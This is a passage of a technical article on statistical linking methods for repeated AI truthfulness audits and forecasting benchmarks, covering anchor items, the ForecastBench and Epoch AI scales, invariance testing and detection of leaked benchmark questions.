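Real tests produce the same pattern. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs quarterly contests for AI forecasting bots, and the bots' scores fell in one fourth-quarter contest. According to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, the organisers had deliberately asked more uncertain questions, and they strongly believed that this lowered the scores even though the bots had become more skilled.

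### Pairing the answers

The 13-point error is probably too large, because both versions answered the same 20 anchors. If they mostly get the same items right, the difference between them varies less than it would for two unrelated sets of answers. To use this, auditors count the anchors *gained* (untruthful before, truthful now) and *lost* (the reverse). With $g$ gained and $l$ lost out of $n$, the standard error of the change is

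$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, gains exceed losses by one, which can happen in several ways:

| Gained | Lost | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 2 | +5 points | 11.1 points |
| 4 | 3 | +5 points | 13.2 points |
| 5 | 4 | +5 points | 15.0 points |

The third row shows the result expected if the answers were independent, so it matches the earlier figure. If only one answer changed, the error is less than half as large, and a steep fall in ability becomes much less likely. Auditors can calculate this only if they kept the answers to each item, because the two percentages don't include them.

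Pairing still can't prove the gain. If the versions were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so one gain is no more informative than one coin toss. These 20 anchors could never have proved an improvement, because the old version failed only five of them. Even the best possible result, five gains and no losses, would miss the usual 5% threshold, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

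If the old snapshot is still available, the auditors would learn more by running it on all 60 new items. Suppose it gets 38 right and the new version gets 42, with seven items gained and three lost. The new version is ahead by 6.7 points, with a standard error of 5.2. That doesn't prove an improvement, but the error is much smaller than with 20 anchors, and both versions were tested on the same news. Metaculus similarly compared bots with professional forecasters using only questions that both groups had answered, and tested the differences question by question.

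### Mean, mean-sigma and characteristic-curve linking

With more systems, auditors can estimate the difficulty of each item separately. Each round's analysis then produces its own list of anchor difficulties, and linking means finding the numbers $A$ and $B$ that convert the second round's scale to the first:

$$\theta_{\text{first scale}} = A\,\theta_{\text{second scale}} + B$$

*Mean linking* sets $A = 1$ and chooses $B$ so that the anchors have the same average difficulty in both rounds. The 60-item example used a simple form of it. Mean linking is enough for the Rasch model, where only the zero point is arbitrary, and it is often the only realistic choice for an audit of a few chatbots.

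In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary as well, because one can double all abilities and difficulties and halve all discriminations without changing any prediction. *Mean-sigma linking* therefore also matches the spread of the anchor difficulties:

$$A = \frac{\text{standard deviation in first round}}{\text{standard deviation in second round}}, \qquad B = \text{mean in first round} - A \times \text{mean in second round}$$

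Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale, and −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the second. Then $A = 2$ and $B = 1$, and an ability of 0.3 in the second round becomes 1.6 on the first scale. Mean linking would give 1.05.

Costa found a case where a simple shift didn't fit. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. When METR revised its test, seven systems had results from both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A system that could handle tasks twice as long as another system could on the old version could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long on the new one. An analyst who added the same correction to every system would have misjudged the strongest and weakest systems.

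In mean-sigma linking, one badly estimated anchor can distort the unit. If the hardest anchor in the example were estimated at 1.5 instead of 0.5 in the second round, $A$ would fall from 2 to about 1.2, and the ability of 0.3 would become 0.86 instead of 1.6. Such errors are common for very hard items because almost no system answers them correctly.

*Characteristic-curve linking* is less sensitive to this. An item's characteristic curve gives the probability of a truthful answer at each level of ability. The method due to Haebara chooses $A$ and $B$ to make the two rounds' curves for each anchor as similar as possible:

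$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} \int \big[P_j^{\text{first}}(\theta) - P_j^{\text{second}}\big((\theta - B)/A\big)\big]^2 \, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The sum runs over the anchors, and the weight $w(\theta)$ is largest at the values of $\theta$ where most systems fall. For a very hard anchor, both curves are close to zero across that range, so an error in its estimated difficulty hardly affects the result. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the anchors' curves first and then matches the totals.

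Characteristic-curve linking is worth the extra work when auditors have enough systems to fit the two-parameter model and some anchors are very easy or very hard. With good data, the choice of linking method may not matter much. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) compared four methods for converting between two clinical scales for Machado-Joseph disease, a neurological disorder. Mean-sigma and Stocking–Lord did best, and Haebara's method did not beat mean-sigma despite being more elaborate.

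### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events, with new questions every two weeks. In the first round, in July 2024, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) also answered 200 of the questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Everyone answered the same questions, so the comparison was direct. As of July 2026, the institute had not asked the superforecasters again and was comparing their 2024 forecasts with new AI systems' forecasts on entirely different questions.

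The basic measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's average score depends on which questions they got. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore introduced a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

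Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. For these, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with *two-way fixed effects*, a model that gives one number to each forecaster and one to each question. With $S_{fi}$ as the Brier score of forecaster $f$ on question $i$,

$$S_{fi} = \mu + \alpha_f + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{fi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_f$ is how much worse than average the forecaster is, $\gamma_i$ is how much harder than average the question is, and $\varepsilon_{fi}$ is what remains. The adjusted score is the forecaster's average of $S_{fi} - \gamma_i$. An invented example shows how this connects forecasters who share no questions:

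| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | – |
| Older model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| New model | – | 0.15 |

The older model answered both sets and scored 0.06 worse on the 2026 questions, so the method treats those questions as 0.06 harder. With that adjustment, the new model would have scored about 0.09 on the 2024 questions, only 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

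The result depends on the assumption that the older model, which serves as the reference, forecasts as well as before. A model with outdated knowledge may do worse on recent events. If that explains 0.02 of the 0.06, the 2026 questions are only 0.04 harder and the new model is 0.03 behind. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding from its difficulty estimates any model whose training data ended more than a year earlier. The link from 2024 to 2026 therefore has to pass through several generations of models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so their comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

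The other half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, the main leaderboard uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f - o)^2 - (\text{market price} - o)^2$$

If a forecaster says 70%, the market says 60% and the event happens, the adjusted score is $0.09 - 0.16 = -0.07$. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that this subtraction can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount. It can affect the ranking only when their questions differ.

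In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts to test how well the adjustment works. When a question was harder for the market by some amount, Dominus found, the average forecaster's score got worse by only about two-thirds of that amount. ForecastBench subtracts the whole amount, so the average forecaster gains an undeserved advantage from questions the market found hard. This made little difference for the superforecasters, since correcting for their mix of questions would move their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

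A second finding affects anyone who compares leaderboards from different dates. In March 2026 the institute began to publish scores as a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score. For market questions, the leaderboard first adds back the average difficulty $C$ of all market questions:

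$$\text{index} = 100 \times \big(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\big)$$

Between April and August 2026, $C$ rose by 37% as more questions resolved. This lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The rise in $C$ also made AI progress look smaller than it was. The best AI index went from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August, but by this formula, a system at 75.8 in April with an unchanged adjusted score would have dropped to about 72 by August. The leading system had therefore improved by almost 5 points on the August scale.

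The institute concluded in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that AI developers now know what types of data question to expect, whereas the superforecasters did not in 2024. It also objects that some systems copy the market prices in their prompts. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they usually do better in teams.

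Even a perfect link between rounds would not answer the objection about copying, which concerns what the benchmark measures. The objection about known question types does concern the link, since developers may have prepared their models for these questions without making them better forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A new round is the best remedy, because people and current AI systems could again answer the same questions on the same day.

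### Epoch AI's common scale for benchmarks

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind extended linking from single questions to whole benchmarks. AI systems often master a benchmark within a year or two, after which it no longer separates them, and researchers switch to a harder one. To connect the old benchmarks with the new, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were one item in a two-parameter model:

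$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of all possible pairs, but the models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. To fix the scale, WinoGrande's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1.

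The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. This method can compare the two models even if no single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-4 and hard enough for GPT-5.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that this number predicts most scores fairly well, but with systematic exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Such differences would matter in a truthfulness audit, because a chatbot may be good at refuting old medical myths and bad at handling breaking news. Auditors could use the same formula to join several truthfulness audits that tested the same models, but they should first check whether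 one number per model fits the results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that an earlier statistical model of TruthfulQA fitted the data poorly, while their own fitted acceptably.

Ho and colleagues also note that many of their scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways, that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet, and that a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice. They also tried to detect a sudden acceleration of AI progress on the common scale. In simulations with no acceleration, their procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, so a bend in a linked trend is weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

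| Method | What connects the rounds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | Repeated questions | The questions are as hard as before |
| Reference models | Unchanged snapshots | The snapshots are as able on the new items as on the old |
| ForecastBench, data questions | Models that took part in several rounds | A harder question is harder by the same amount for everyone |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Market prices | A question is as much harder for forecasters as for the market |
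| Epoch AI's scale | Models with scores on several benchmarks | One number describes a model's capability |

### How many anchors, and which ones

School exams can manage with a few dozen anchors because thousands of pupils answer each one. An audit of one chatbot has only two sets of answers to compare, so it needs many more. Let $d$ be the share of anchors on which the two versions' answers differ, and $\delta$ the change that the auditors want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

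$$n = \frac{7.84\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

anchors, where 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used earlier for audits with new claims.

| Share of anchors answered differently | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 71 |
| 20% | 619 | 149 |
| 35% (about what independent answers would give) | 1,090 | 267 |

An audit that can include only 20 or 30 anchors should therefore test several chatbots on them and report the average change, or rely on reference models. Costa calculated that an audit using shared models would need 23 to 31 of them to detect a slope 10% away from a uniform shift, if their results were as spread out as in the links Costa studied. With the six and seven systems actually available, Costa could reliably detect only a departure of about 25%.

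The anchors should have the same mix of topics and prompt styles as the whole test. Suppose half the items are about health and half about politics, and a new version is 20 points better on health and 20 points worse on politics. Its overall ability hasn't changed, but if 15 of the 20 anchors are about health, they will show a gain of 10 points. Li, Chen and Li (2018), in *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests*, warn that using only multiple-choice anchors can introduce errors when a school test also contains written answers. Likewise, an audit that uses neutral, leading and malign prompts should include all three among its anchors.

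Anchors should also vary in difficulty. An item that every version gets right can't reveal an improvement. It takes about five items that a chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time to provide as much information as one that it gets right half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang keep an item only if at least one of their reference models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Costa recommends choosing shared systems or items across the whole range of earlier scores. Auditors should include some anchors too hard for today's chatbots, since the rest may be too easy for later versions.

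Like the retest items for ageing claims, anchors should stay secret while they are in use. If an anchor leaks, the link will make the new items look harder than they are, which can hide a real decline. In the 60-item example, a single leaked anchor could account for the whole gain. Secrecy is never complete, because the company that runs a chatbot can see every prompt, but auditors can avoid publishing the anchors and mix them with other questions. They can also keep a second, unused set and compare the chatbot's estimated ability on both. If the estimate is much higher on the old set, those anchors may have leaked.

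When auditors retire an anchor, they can publish it with the saved answers so outsiders can check the earlier results. The replacements should run alongside the old anchors for at least one round. With 120 anchors, for example, auditors could replace 30 in each round, so any two consecutive rounds share 90. They should retire an anchor early if its correct answer changes or tests show that it no longer works as before.

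### How linking error builds up over many rounds

If auditors use the same anchors in every round, the error doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The changes from round 1 to round 2 and from round 2 to round 3 add up to the change from round 1 to round 3. A lucky result in round 2 raises the first change and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out.

It no longer cancels when the anchors change along the way. If round 2 is linked to round 1 through one set of anchors and to round 3 through another, luck on one set doesn't offset luck on the other. With $k$ links and a standard error of $e$ for each, the error of the whole chain is about

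$$e\sqrt{k}$$

Bias grows faster because errors in the same direction add up. If news coverage makes the anchor questions a little easier between every two rounds, each link exaggerates the chatbots' improvement.

| Number of links | Random error, if each link has 5 points | Bias, if each link has 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 10 points | 4 points |
| 12 | 17 points | 12 points |

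A year of monthly links could therefore hide a large change or make one appear where none occurred, even if every link looks acceptable. The best protection is a direct link to an early round. Auditors can reserve a small set of anchors for use only once a year, or rerun the first round's snapshot for as long as it is available.

The Duolingo English Test, a language exam with tens of thousands of items, takes a similar approach. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on about a year of data. The trial analysed four quarters separately and linked the first, second and fourth directly to the third, instead of chaining each quarter to the one before. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. The method allows individual anchors to become easier or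 harder, as long as the anchors as a group stay equally hard.

They also include the uncertainty of the link in the final results. They calculate $A$ and $B$ for each of 200 plausible sets of item difficulties, and each set produces its own scores. Auditors with a small test can do something similar by drawing anchors at random from their own list, allowing repeats, until they have as many as before, and then redoing the whole link. They repeat both steps a thousand times. In the 60-item example, the results would range from a clear decline to a clear improvement, which a margin of error for the 60 items alone would not show.

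## Testing whether the shared questions still measure the same thing

Redrawing the anchors at random shows how much a link depends on the auditors' choice of anchors, but not whether the anchors themselves have changed. Every linking method that relies on anchor items assumes they are stable. In *Growing Pains*, for example, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues hold the settings of all earlier questions fixed each time they add a new benchmark.

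### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists face this problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups, such as people in two countries, and want to compare the averages. In a repeated audit, the groups are the systems tested in the first round and those tested in the second. Let $x_{jr}$ be a system's score on anchor $j$ in round $r$, for example the share of repeated tries it answers truthfully. The standard model is a straight line:

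$$x_{jr} = \nu_{jr} + \lambda_{jr}\,\theta + \varepsilon_{jr}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's underlying truthfulness. The *loading* $\lambda_{jr}$ is how much the score on the anchor rises with truthfulness, and the *intercept* $\nu_{jr}$ is how high that score is at a given level of truthfulness. The *residual* $\varepsilon_{jr}$ is everything else that affects the score, with variance $\sigma^2_{jr}$.

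*Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses the definition of measurement invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here, it is

$$F(x \mid \theta, r) = F(x \mid \theta)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. Once we know how truthful a system is, knowing the round doesn't help us predict its score. Researchers usually test for this in four steps, each of which adds a condition to the previous ones.

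| Level | Condition | What auditors can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | The equation above holds in both rounds, with the same trait $\theta$ | Only whether the anchors still reflect one trait |
| Same loadings (metric) | $\lambda_{j1} = \lambda_{j2}$ | Gaps between systems |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | $\nu_{j1} = \nu_{j2}$ | Average truthfulness |
| Same residuals (strict) | $\sigma^2_{j1} = \sigma^2_{j2}$ | The spread of scores |

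Equal loadings are enough for comparing gaps because two systems in the same round share an intercept, which cancels when one subtracts their scores. Auditors could then say whether two chatbots are further apart than last year, but not whether either has improved. For the change in the average score, the intercepts don't cancel:

$$\bar{x}_{j2} - \bar{x}_{j1} = (\nu_{j2} - \nu_{j1}) + \lambda_j(\bar\theta_2 - \bar\theta_1)$$

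Suppose the loading is 0.2, average truthfulness is 1 in both rounds, and the intercept rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because somebody debunked the claim. The average score rises from 60% to 70%, as it would if the intercept had stayed at 0.4 and average truthfulness had risen from 1 to 1.5.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which draws on guides by Vandenberg and Lance and by Putnick and Bornstein, holds that comparisons of group averages cannot be interpreted until researchers have shown that intercepts are equal across the groups. It treats comparisons between model versions as a question of stability and does not require a formal invariance test for them. That is reasonable if auditors only report that scores changed. If they conclude that a chatbot became more truthful, they are comparing averages of an underlying trait and need to show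 equal intercepts.

When answers are scored only as truthful or untruthful, the item's difficulty replaces the intercept and its discrimination replaces the loading. The Rasch model assumes equal discrimination, so auditors who use it mainly have to check whether difficulties have changed.

### What leaks, web search and refusals do to the anchors

A leaked anchor becomes easier only for versions trained after the leak. If those versions have memorised the answer, the anchor's loading also falls towards zero, because even a model that usually repeats falsehoods now gets it right. A leak shows up in the results when accuracy on a few anchors jumps to nearly 100% but doesn't change on rewordings of the same questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a related pattern in a single model's answers, where passing very hard items while failing easy ones is suspicious even if the total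 score is ordinary.

Wrong answer keys can also reveal a leak. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 benchmark questions and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, judging by a consensus of strong AI models. One *reward model*, which rates other models' answers during training, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel note that this model may have seen the questions or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

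Adding web search can change the structure of the test, because the score then also depends on how well the chatbot searches and chooses sources, which may have little to do with how truthful it is without search. Anchors with prominent fact-checks become easier, while those about obscure claims may become harder, so difficulty shifts in groups according to what a search returns. These shifts should mostly disappear when auditors turn search off. For a claim about the live product, search is part of the system and the gain is real, but anchors that are mostly well-known myths will overstate how much of that gain applies to new rumours.

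A new refusal policy is easy to recognise if auditors score the anchor questions in two ways. Suppose a company makes its chatbot decline all questions about elections. The election anchors will seem easier if auditors count repeated falsehoods, because a refusal repeats none, but harder if they count refutations, because a refusal refutes none. An anchor that had really become easier would look easier on both measures, so it is worth running every test of the anchors under both scoring rules.

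### Testing the anchors one by one

Auditors rarely have enough systems to estimate every loading and intercept, so they usually test each anchor separately for differential item functioning. They first have to match the systems on ability. Otherwise, if the second round's chatbots are better, every anchor will seem to have become easier.

The *Mantel–Haenszel* method sorts systems into groups with similar scores on the anchors, then compares the two rounds within each group. In group $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of second-round systems that answered the anchor truthfully and untruthfully, let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same numbers for the first round, and let $N_k$ be the total. The method estimates how many times higher the odds of a truthful answer are in the second round at equal ability:

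$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

An unchanged anchor has an $\alpha$ of about 1. Suppose the truthful answers to one anchor rise from 4 to 17 among 20 weaker systems, and from 12 to 19 among 20 stronger ones. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{17 \times 16/40 + 19 \times 8/40}{3 \times 4/40 + 1 \times 12/40} \approx 18$$

and the anchor has become much easier.

The second method starts from the change in each anchor's log-odds, $d_j$, and subtracts the average change across all anchors, $\bar{d}$, which stands for the change in ability. What remains is the *difficulty shift*, and auditors compare it with its standard error:

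$$z_j = \frac{d_j - \bar{d}}{\sqrt{SE_{j1}^2 + SE_{j2}^2}}, \qquad SE_{jr} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\text{truthful}} + \frac{1}{\text{untruthful}}}$$

Testing many anchors produces false alarms. With 20 unchanged anchors and the usual 5% threshold, at least one will look suspicious about 64% of the time. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure should keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of flagged anchors, on average. Auditors rank the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than $0.05 \times \text{rank}/n$. They then flag the anchor with that p-value and every anchor ranked before it.

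Auditors can remove flagged anchors from the link, or keep them in the audit but *free* them, which means estimating a separate difficulty for each one in each round. They then relink the rounds, retest all the anchors against the cleaned set, and repeat until the list of flagged anchors stops changing. Testing specialists call this process *purification*.

Auditors should publish the result both with and without the flagged anchors, because dropping questions can change the conclusion. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks with results from thousands of models. They kept the half of the questions that behaved most alike for different model families, such as Llama and Qwen. Overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs of models from different families that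 had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11–25% when they kept a random half of similar make-up. They caution that the retained questions are not a better measure and do not justify deleting the others.

Reading the flagged questions may not show why they shifted. Zheng and Yang had two AI annotators compare 250 of these questions with matched controls, without being told which were which, and found no reliable difference in any of ten types of content.

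### Two leaked anchors out of ten

Suppose auditors give ten anchors to 40 systems in each round. The systems in the second round are no more truthful than those in the first, but two anchors have leaked.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 clean anchors | 26 of 40 truthful (65%) | 26 of 40 truthful (65%) |
| Each of the 2 leaked anchors | 16 of 40 truthful (40%) | 36 of 40 truthful (90%) |
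| All ten anchors | 240 of 400 truthful (60%) | 280 of 400 truthful (70%) |

The average score on the anchors rises by 10 points. On the log-odds scale, each leaked anchor rises by

$$\ln\frac{36}{4} - \ln\frac{16}{24} = 2.60$$

and the clean ones don't move, so the average rise is 0.52 logits. Mean linking treats this as an increase in ability, which makes all the new items in the second round look 0.52 logits harder than they are.

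To test the anchors, the auditors subtract 0.52 from each change. The difficulty of the leaked anchors then falls by $2.60 - 0.52 = 2.08$ logits, with a standard error of 0.62. That is 3.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0008, below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.01 for the second-ranked of ten anchors. The clean anchors seem to have become 0.52 logits harder, but this is only 1.1 standard errors, so none of them is flagged.

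Without the two leaked anchors, the estimated change in ability is zero. The auditors should report that truthful answers to the ten anchors rose from 60% to 70%, and that two anchors accounted for the whole rise.

### Judging anchors by other anchors

In the example, the clean anchors seemed to become harder, although they had not changed, because the test measures each anchor against the average of all ten, including the leaked ones. The test detects only differences between anchors, because the answers would be the same whether every system became one logit more truthful or every anchor became one logit easier.

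If eight of the ten anchors had leaked instead of two, the average rise would be 2.08 logits. The leaked anchors would be only 0.52 above that average, too little to flag, while the two clean ones would be 2.08 below it, or 4.4 standard errors. The auditors would remove the only two clean anchors and report an even larger false improvement. If all ten had leaked equally, the auditors would flag none of them, because none would differ from the average.

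To break the circle, auditors need evidence from outside the anchor set. Testing the first round's snapshot again can reveal changes in scoring, and in the news if the snapshot can search the web. It can't reveal a leak into the new version's training data, because the old snapshot never saw that data. For leaks, auditors can compare each anchor with a fresh rewording of itself:

$$\text{leak effect} = (\text{original} - \text{reworded})_{\text{new version}} - (\text{original} - \text{reworded})_{\text{old version}}$$

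If the new version scores 90% on the original questions and 70% on the reworded ones, and the old version scores 68% and 66%, the estimated leak effect is the new version's 20-point gap minus the old version's 2-point gap, or 18 points. The old version's gap is subtracted because rewording can itself make a question easier or harder.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested a similar comparison on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked benchmark questions. After they corrected for the difference in difficulty between the original questions and the rewordings, these models scored on average 18.7 points higher on the originals. The method flagged 75% of these models and neither of two models trained only on legitimate material. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points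 lower on the rewordings, so without the correction the method would have flagged them too.

The method missed models trained on the rewordings, so auditors should keep their rewordings as secret as the original questions. Newly written questions testing the same skills did detect those models.

Xiao and Cheng also tried a more obvious approach. They took models whose training data could have included a benchmark and compared them with models too old to have been trained on it. In one set of 12 models, none was old enough to serve as a comparison for nine of the 11 benchmarks. In a larger set of 69, the old models were few and weak, and the estimated effect on a maths benchmark changed sign depending on how they averaged it.

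Among 47 publicly released models, rankings based on original and reworded questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. This supports comparing models at one point in time, but is much less useful for auditing trends. If every new chatbot has memorised the same anchor questions, their ranking stays correct while they all appear to improve. Xiao and Cheng's method also can't detect contamination that affects every model equally.

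### Evidence from translated questions

The closest large studies of how individual questions shift for AI systems compare languages rather than dates. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models translated maths problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. They tested the same models in every language, as an auditor might test the same snapshots in two rounds. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They then calculated each remaining question's difficulty shift relative to English and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate.

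On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions shifted significantly. The rate was highest in Swahili, at 69% for general knowledge. Across all tested questions, the average shift was large enough to change the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points. So a question's difficulty for the same models can vary greatly between languages, even after correcting for each language's overall difficulty. However, the anchors came from the same data, and a stable ranking can't rule out a shift that they all share.

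These rates are not estimates of how many audit anchors drift in a year, because translation changes every word of a question, while a repeated anchor keeps its wording and only the circumstances change.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they are truthful, but they examined the anchor problem more closely. They put 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 models, ten times each. When they tried purification, no anchors were left, because a prompt that behaved the same in one language often shifted in another. They instead used the 40 prompts that shifted least as anchors and allowed these to shift slightly.

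The researchers then simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted, and checked how many of those their method wrongly chose as anchors.

| Share of all prompts that shifted | Shifted anchors, if shifts go both ways equally | Shifted anchors, if shifts resemble the real data | Shifted anchors, if all shifts go one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
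| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts shifted in the same direction, the method did worse than the roughly 50% expected from choosing anchors at random. This case should worry auditors most, because leaks and new fact-checks both make anchors easier. The results based on real data are less informative than they look, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the shifts for that part using their own anchors. They describe it as a check of self-consistency, not independent validation.

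There is much less research on changes between model versions. Zheng and Yang cite a 2026 Stanford course project by Keao Xu on whether question difficulty and discrimination stay stable across generations of language models. They say the project only partly adjusts for ability and doesn't validate its results on separate models. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) say education and AI evaluation share the challenge of measuring a capability that changes over time, possibly because of the testing itself. There seems to be no comparable published study of truthfulness questions put to successive versions of the same chatbots, so auditors have to measure the rate of drift themselves.

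### Too few chatbots, and perhaps no single trait

The main objection to all these tests is that they were designed for thousands of pupils who answer independently, while an audit may have ten chatbots, some built on related models. If the leaked anchors in the example had been given to ten systems instead of 40, truthful answers would have risen from 4 to 9 out of 10. The difficulty shift would be the same 2.08 logits, but its standard error would double to 1.24. The shift would then be only 1.7 standard errors, so the auditors would not flag either anchor, and the false improvement would remain in the results.

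In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. With few models, or with models clustered at certain levels of ability, the faster methods could give unreliable results for individual questions and for rankings. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Even a simple link between test versions can depend on one system. When Costa compared two versions of METR's test, leaving out one of the seven systems gave a slope between 1.13 and 1.28, depending on which one was left out.

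One response is to pool many more models. Auditors can run the anchors on dozens of downloadable models at little cost, but they should avoid near-copies. Land and Bikel excluded any pair of models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations included up to four settings of the same model, and these usually behaved alike. When they kept only one setting for each of the 16 models, the ranking by ability hardly changed. That supports their results, but it also suggests that 61 configurations provide much less information than 61 separate models would.

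The pool also has to include versions trained after an anchor may have leaked, because only those versions can reveal a leak. Older downloadable models can show how hard the anchor originally was.

Another reply is to use *priors*, assumptions about how large shifts are likely to be before one sees the answers. If auditors expect shifts to follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the estimate becomes

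$$\text{adjusted shift} = \text{measured shift} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

This prevents a few odd answers from producing a dramatic result, but it can also hide a leak. With ten chatbots and $\tau = 0.5$, the estimated shift of the leaked anchors falls from 2.08 logits to 0.29. Zhang and colleagues used a *horseshoe prior* for the non-anchor prompts, which pulls small shifts towards zero but leaves large, well-supported ones mostly intact. Although no prior can replace missing data, this one suits leaks better.

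A more basic form of the objection is that the systems may not have a single trait called truthfulness, and testing more chatbots would not solve that. If a new version improves only on health questions, the health anchors will look as though they had leaked, and purification may remove them, which would hide a real improvement.

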